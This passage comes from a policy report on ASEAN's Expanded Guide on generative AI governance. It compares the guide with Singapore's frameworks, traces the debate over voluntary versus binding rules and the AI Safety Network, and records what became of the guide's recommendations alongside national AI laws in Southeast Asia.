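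Developers commonly make a model safer by having people rate its answers and then training it to produce the kind they prefer. Singapore's framework, from the AI Verify Foundation, warns that this method has limitations. It calls for tests that would catch dangerous abilities early, such as a model's ability to copy itself without human help, and for work on the inner structure of neural networks to find where bad behaviour comes from. ASEAN's recommendation on research doesn't name any particular topic or offer any money, whereas Singapore had put an initial S$50 million into a single research centre for trustworthy technology.

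Under public good, ASEAN's recommendation on public education also leaves out a useful suggestion from Singapore's framework, that digital literacy programmes warn people against "anthropomorphising" AI.

### Dilution or a sensible fit?

These differences may exist because ten governments had to agree on the text. Much of what was left out (liability, insurance, oversight thresholds, required tests) would cost developers money or give governments new powers. Governments tend to drop such provisions first when all of them must agree.

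The other explanation is that ASEAN wrote the guide to fit its own powers. It has no AI regulator, and its members make their own liability laws, so nobody at ASEAN could have carried out a regional recommendation to change those laws. ASEAN can bring people together, collect examples and publish common standards, and the guide is strongest where those powers help most, as with shared data and tests in local languages. The guide's vagueness may sometimes be deliberate, since it repeatedly recommends that ASEAN align with bodies such as ISO and the OECD, and detailed regional rules could have clashed with theirs.

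ASEAN's lack of legal power seems to explain the changes on liability, insurance and thresholds, but it doesn't explain those on disclosure well. ASEAN needs no legal power to publish a list of seven items for companies to use, suggest a deadline or warn about anthropomorphism. So the text does look diluted in places, although Singapore's original was already fairly weak. Singapore's "could be considered" became "explore a common understanding", which is less of a weakening than the list of omissions suggests.

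### What Singapore has issued since

Singapore has meanwhile filled in several parts of its own framework. The food-label idea was one of the first to become a practical document. In July 2026 IMDA published its *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*. Under these, companies should give each public chatbot a plain-language information card that explains what the chatbot can and can't do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report a problem. Statements on the card must be specific, so "We take safety seriously" doesn't count. A company meets the minimum with one such statement on each topic, a short safety warning at first use, and an easy route to the card from inside the chatbot.

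The IMDA guidelines also suggest that makers of companion chatbots explain how they prevent "excessive emotional reliance". The Expanded Guide makes no such suggestion. The card is voluntary, and in September 2026 Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, described it to parliament as a baseline. Teo said that Google, Meta, the airline SIA and two banks would use the guidelines as a reference, which commits them to less than adopting the card would.

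The rules on personal data are firmer. The AI Verify Foundation framework had advised governments to explain how their existing privacy laws apply to generative AI, and Singapore's regulator, PDPC (2026), did so on 20 July 2026. Its guidelines are advisory, but they interpret an act that binds companies, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore AI-specific notification requirement* (2026) points out. A company that needs consent to train a large generative model on personal data has to mention the AI training expressly, because a general notice about "new product development" isn't enough. Teo gave the example of a customer service team that wants to train a model on recorded calls. The team could change its privacy policy and the script that staff read to callers, then use the recordings of those who agree.

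According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* (2026), the guidelines also cover web scraping, the division of duties between the companies involved, and requests from individuals about their data. The Expanded Guide left open the legal basis for web scraping.

The newest subject is AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a company database. ASEAN mentions "agentic" AI only among long-term risks. On 22 January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for companies that use agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Singapore revised it in May after more than 60 companies commented.

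The revised document, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), starts from the risk that an agent that misreads a request may make a payment or change a customer's record, where a chatbot might produce a bad paragraph. The framework therefore advises companies to limit in advance which systems an agent can reach and to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps. Because people who approve hundreds of requests may stop reading them, it suggests that companies monitor how often staff overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. It also advises companies to release agents gradually, keep monitoring them afterwards, and tell users what an agent can do and which data it can see.

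None of these documents applies outside Singapore, but the country will chair ASEAN in 2027. Teo said it would use the year to bring the region's approaches to data "closer together", but did not say whether Singapore's new guidelines would be the model.

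## How was it received, and what has followed?

Few people outside government and law firms wrote about the Expanded Guide when it came out, and hardly anyone criticised it. There has been livelier debate about whether Southeast Asia should rely on voluntary guides at all. Much of that debate concerns the 2024 Guide or discusses the two together, so it only partly applies to the Expanded Guide.

### First reactions

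The main news story, Juwita's (2025) *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* in The Jakarta Post, listed the six risks and explained that member states could adopt the recommendations voluntarily. The Phnom Penh Post (2025) and Asia News Network reprinted it. Juwita made a small mistake in writing that advanced generative AI was "not yet widespread across the region", when ASEAN had said this about the risks.

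Law firms mostly summarised the guide for clients. Baker McKenzie advised "all stakeholders" to use it as a reference point and adopt its best practices. Rajah & Tann Asia noted that the guide's recommendations address only the ASEAN level. The lawyers Lim and Seah, in *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics Covering Generative AI Released*, identified some areas where organisations should act and others they should monitor. This is probably the most practical way for a company to read the guide, since it can follow the advice on testing for bias now but can only wait to see whether ASEAN agrees on a list of testing tools.

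Business groups responded favorably. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Reaffirms the Importance of a Secure, Inclusive Digital Future* (2025) listed the guide among the results of the Bangkok meeting and reported "notable optimism" in the discussions. Companies had little reason to object to a guide they could ignore without penalty. They respond differently to binding rules. Two days before Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked Hanoi for an 18-month moratorium, according to Kashyap's *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (2026).

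Civil society groups seem to have published almost nothing about the guide. The Southeast Asian journalists who campaigned against AI scrapers aimed their complaints at technology companies and copyright law. More groups might have commented if ASEAN had held a public consultation on a draft.

### Should the rules be voluntary?

Huang and Lee, writing on the website LawTech.Asia, give the fullest defence of the guides. They argue that ASEAN governments should base their national frameworks on the two guides instead of copying the EU, China or the United States. They think the guides suit conditions in Southeast Asia, and that a shared starting point would make it easier for companies to operate across borders. They accept that each government would still have to adapt the text to its own laws and to local attitudes to risk.

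Huang is Google's head of AI policy for the Asia-Pacific, although the site's editor notes that both authors wrote in a personal capacity. Google's obvious interest in light regulation doesn't make the argument wrong. A bigger problem is that the argument fits the 2024 Guide much better, because the Expanded Guide has no recommendations written for national governments.

In *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance*, Trajano (2025), a research fellow in Singapore, argues for moving towards binding rules. Trajano mentions only the 2024 Guide. People already use AI to make deepfakes during elections, Trajano writes, and bad actors can exploit gaps in the law. Trajano adds that disputes about AI are harder to settle without firm legal standards, and that clear standards might attract investors who want a trustworthy place to build.

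But Trajano also explains why ASEAN began with soft law, meaning guidance that nobody can enforce. ASEAN has no parliament that could pass a regional law, and its members differ greatly in what they could enforce. In September 2025, Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos had neither a national AI strategy nor an AI agency. Trajano therefore wants the best-prepared countries to legislate first, and worries that Singapore will set a bad example if it doesn't.

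In Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules*, Kyle Dane Ballogan discusses both guides and calls for a binding regional agreement, because disinformation campaigns and cyber-attacks cross borders and national rules alone can't deal with them. Ballogan points to the EU's AI Act, which phases in its duties and makes them heavier for riskier systems. Ballogan also cites a precedent within ASEAN, a 2002 treaty on smoke from forest fires. That precedent isn't encouraging, since Indonesia, where much of the smoke comes from, didn't ratify the treaty until 2014.

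The usual reply is that voluntary rules suit countries with very different capacities. Experts in the region told consultants who wrote a roadmap for ASEAN that top-down approaches "seldom deliver results in ASEAN" (ASEAN, 2025). This argument is serious because a government that can't yet enforce a data protection law is unlikely to inspect AI systems well. A demanding regional standard might therefore go unenforced in some countries, while an undemanding one would add nothing in Singapore.

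In *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026) grant that soft law gives governments flexibility but warn that people and firms may get different levels of protection depending on the country. Phased deadlines would help with part of the capacity problem. Vietnam's law, for example, gives systems already in use 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. But the extra time only helps if a government uses it to hire and train people who can check compliance.

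Voluntary guidance from a body that also inspects firms is a middle course, and it can work quite well. Kashyap describes how the Monetary Authority of Singapore published good practices for banks that use AI. It can't fine a bank for departing from them, but it licenses and inspects banks, and a bank that ignores the advice may face closer scrutiny. The Expanded Guide has no such inspector behind it, though a national regulator could choose to play that role.

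Han-Wei Liu, a law professor at Singapore Management University, is more positive about the present arrangement. According to the abstract reproduced in *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (Solum, 2026), Liu regards the regional guides as a voluntary "floor" that largely agrees with frameworks from the OECD, UNESCO, the UN General Assembly and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. National governments then build on it in different ways. Liu compares Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore with the EU and finds that none of the four reproduces the EU's system. Liu therefore rejects the common view of ASEAN as a "rule-taker" that adopts whatever larger powers decide.

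Liu's evidence of independence comes mainly from the national laws and proposals. Liu acknowledges that the regional guides mostly agree with what international bodies had already said. Calling the Expanded Guide a "floor" is also generous, because a government can go below it without breaking any promise. Liu argues more persuasively that having a dedicated AI act is a poor measure of how well a country governs AI. Singapore has no such act, but it has capable regulators and many existing laws that apply to AI. A country that passes a new AI act might lack both the staff and the supporting laws to make it work.

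ASEAN may get a binding digital agreement anyway. At their 48th summit, in 2026, the leaders said they looked forward to signing the Digital Economy Framework Agreement at the next summit, according to ASEAN (2026). The agreement covers subjects such as digital trade, electronic payments and data flows. The leaders mentioned AI only as an example of an emerging technology on which members would cooperate, so the agreement is unlikely to be the AI treaty that Ballogan wants.

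### A roadmap for national governments

The *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap (2025-2030)* gives governments the advice that the Expanded Guide lacks. It was meant to complement both the 2024 Guide and the generative AI guidelines, which it calls "upcoming". ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), said in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* that the digital ministers approved the Roadmap along with the Expanded Guide in January 2025, but Ballogan dates the Roadmap's adoption to March.

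The ASEAN Roadmap has one set of actions for the region and another for individual countries, which it groups by readiness. Countries in the "emerging" group should write a national AI strategy, choose an agency to run it and strengthen data protection. The "promising" group should set up a sandbox, where companies can test new products under a regulator's supervision. "Advanced" countries should revise their existing rules as new problems appear. Grouping countries this way seems a better response to unequal capacity than giving every government the same instructions, and no country has to accept weaker principles.

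Like the guides, though, the Roadmap is voluntary. It has also lost its funder, the US Agency for International Development, which the US government closed in 2025.

### The AI Safety Network

The most visible new institution is the ASEAN AI Safety Network. Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN in 2025, announced the plan in January at the Bangkok meeting where the Expanded Guide was released. Its digital ministry then led a feasibility study and consultations with the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*. In Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration establishing the network (ASEAN, 2025).

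The network is voluntary, according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*. Its job is to support the senior digital officials and the working group that wrote the guide. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* says it should gather expertise, guide policy and work with academics, companies and civil society. In January 2026, VietnamPlus' *ASEAN AI Safety Network to be based in Malaysia* reported that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, had said the network's secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur.

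The network fits the guide's recommendation that ASEAN give researchers and national AI safety institutes a place to exchange work. But the guide should not be credited with the idea, because Malaysia presented its plan at the meeting where the guide first appeared. Kao instead linked the network to the Roadmap, and expected the network to be formally established by early 2026, according to Malay Mail (2025). In January 2026 the digital ministers were still discussing how to "operationalise" it, and there has been little public sign since then of research, tests or guidance from the network.

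### Hanoi and the new masterplan

ASEAN's digital ministers met in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January 2026, a year after releasing the guide. They adopted a new five-year plan, the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2030, to steer regional cooperation and help governments update their own digital strategies. JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, lists eight outcomes the plan should achieve. The first concerns infrastructure such as broadband, digital identity systems and data centres.

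In ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), the ministers promised to harmonise AI policy and strengthen "collective safety efforts", with the working group leading and the Safety Network supporting. They also promised to share practices on AI infrastructure and set up sandboxes for regional problems. The declaration doesn't mention either AI guide.

In the joint statement from the same meeting, ASEAN (2026) describes the working group's dialogues and training as "building on" both guides. The ministers also recognised the Expanded Guide by name in the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers’ Joint Statement* (2026). Both statements acknowledge the guide, but neither shows that anyone has carried out a particular recommendation.

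In Hanoi, the ministers welcomed more guidance, including a guide to anti-scam policies. That guide advises governments, telecoms regulators and companies on how to share information and protect people from scam calls and texts. It is closer to what the target of a cloned-voice call needs than anything in the Expanded Guide.

### What happened to the 14 recommendations

The table compares the Expanded ASEAN Guide's recommendations with what ASEAN had visibly done by late 2026.

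| Recommendation | Visible action |
|---|---|
| Common approach to personal data and data governance | Some: continuing work on data transfers between countries, not specific to AI |
| Sharing security knowledge | Some: a regional platform for information on cyber threats, not specific to AI |
| Sharing safety research | Some: the AI Safety Network exists on paper, with a secretariat planned for Kuala Lumpur |
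| Public awareness and education | Some: training and seminars with Google and Microsoft; no sign of a regional public campaign on generative AI |
| Common understanding of shared responsibility | Preliminary: a public-private dialogue on AI, which may or may not have covered the subject |
| Sharing data for regional models | Preliminary: data-sharing platforms are a priority in the Roadmap |
| Regional benchmarks and testing tools | Preliminary: Singapore hosted a joint test with experts from every ASEAN country; no sign of an agreed benchmark or list of tools |
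| Compendium of good uses | Preliminary: the Roadmap proposes a regional repository of use cases |
| Guidelines for development and deployment | No public sign |
| Common disclosure elements | No public sign |
| Common understanding of incident reporting | No public sign |
| Finding security flaws | No public sign |
| Guidelines on security by design | No public sign |
| Content provenance | No public sign |

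Even the four entries marked "some" are weak evidence that the guide changed anything. The security platform belongs to a regional computer emergency response team that ASEAN launched in October 2024, three months before the guide came out. Every member state had joined the platform by May 2025, according to ASEAN. The data work covers template contract terms for sending personal data abroad and international certification schemes for companies, and the ministers didn't connect it to generative AI. On training, IMDA lists a Microsoft seminar in June 2025 and an executive programme held in September with Google and a Singapore policy school. These could be a response to the guide, but IMDA doesn't present them that way.

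Some of the work may not be public. In Hanoi, the ministers approved 17 projects for 2026 without naming them in their statement, and one or two may well concern AI testing or incident reports. They did describe the public-private dialogue, which produced what sounds much like another guide, with "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks" from which each government can choose.

Two years is not long for eleven governments to reach agreement, and benchmarks in many languages take time to develop. The lack of visible progress on disclosure and incident reporting is harder to excuse, because ASEAN could have adapted existing work by Singapore and the OECD.

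### National laws move ahead

National governments have meanwhile introduced binding rules. When Trajano wrote in September 2025, no ASEAN member had a dedicated AI law. Vietnam's, the first comprehensive one in the region, took effect on 1 March 2026. It broadly follows the approach the EU pioneered, setting stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm. According to Kashyap, foreign providers of high-risk systems must keep a contact point in Vietnam, and those whose systems need certification before use must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

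Thailand has been working on drafts for longer. In 2025, Trajano described one that would prohibit some uses, penalise violations and require providers to register high-risk systems such as facial recognition for surveillance. A second draft aimed to lower regulatory barriers for AI companies. Liu's 2026 abstract still lists Thailand's legislation as a draft.

Malaysia's digital minister told parliament on 5 October 2026 that the government would introduce an AI Governance Bill early in 2027. The bill would apply across sectors and complement existing laws.

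Indonesia has chosen to govern AI through two presidential regulations, one containing a roadmap and the other dealing with ethics. Both were still awaiting the president's signature in September 2026, although the Jakarta Post's January 2025 story about the Expanded Guide had linked to an article headlined "Government vows to complete AI regulation in three months". Some of Indonesia's older rules already apply to AI. Its law on electronic transactions treats AI as an "electronic agent" and makes the operator liable unless the user was negligent.

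The Philippines is also moving towards binding rules, but Tupaz and colleagues describe its efforts as scattered across agencies with overlapping mandates. For instance, the election authorities have required transparency about AI in campaigns, while an advisory explains how privacy law applies to AI. In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the House, said the country would present ASEAN with a regulatory framework based on draft Philippine legislation when it chaired the organisation in 2026. There is no public sign that ASEAN adopted such a framework.

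There is also no clear evidence that Vietnam's law or any of these pending texts cites the Expanded Guide. Similar timing and vocabulary are weak evidence of its influence, because words such as "transparency" and "accountability" appear in nearly every AI framework. The parts of these laws that matter most, such as risk categories, registration and penalties, couldn't have come from the guide, which contains none of them.

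The 2024 Guide may have had more direct influence. Brunei has published a national guide with nearly the same title, and Trajano reports that Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos closely follow ASEAN's version. The online document library Open Development Myanmar links to a Khmer version of the Expanded Guide on a Cambodian government website. Cambodia was still consulting the public on its first national AI strategy in mid-2025, so its officials had a chance to use the guide before settling their policy.
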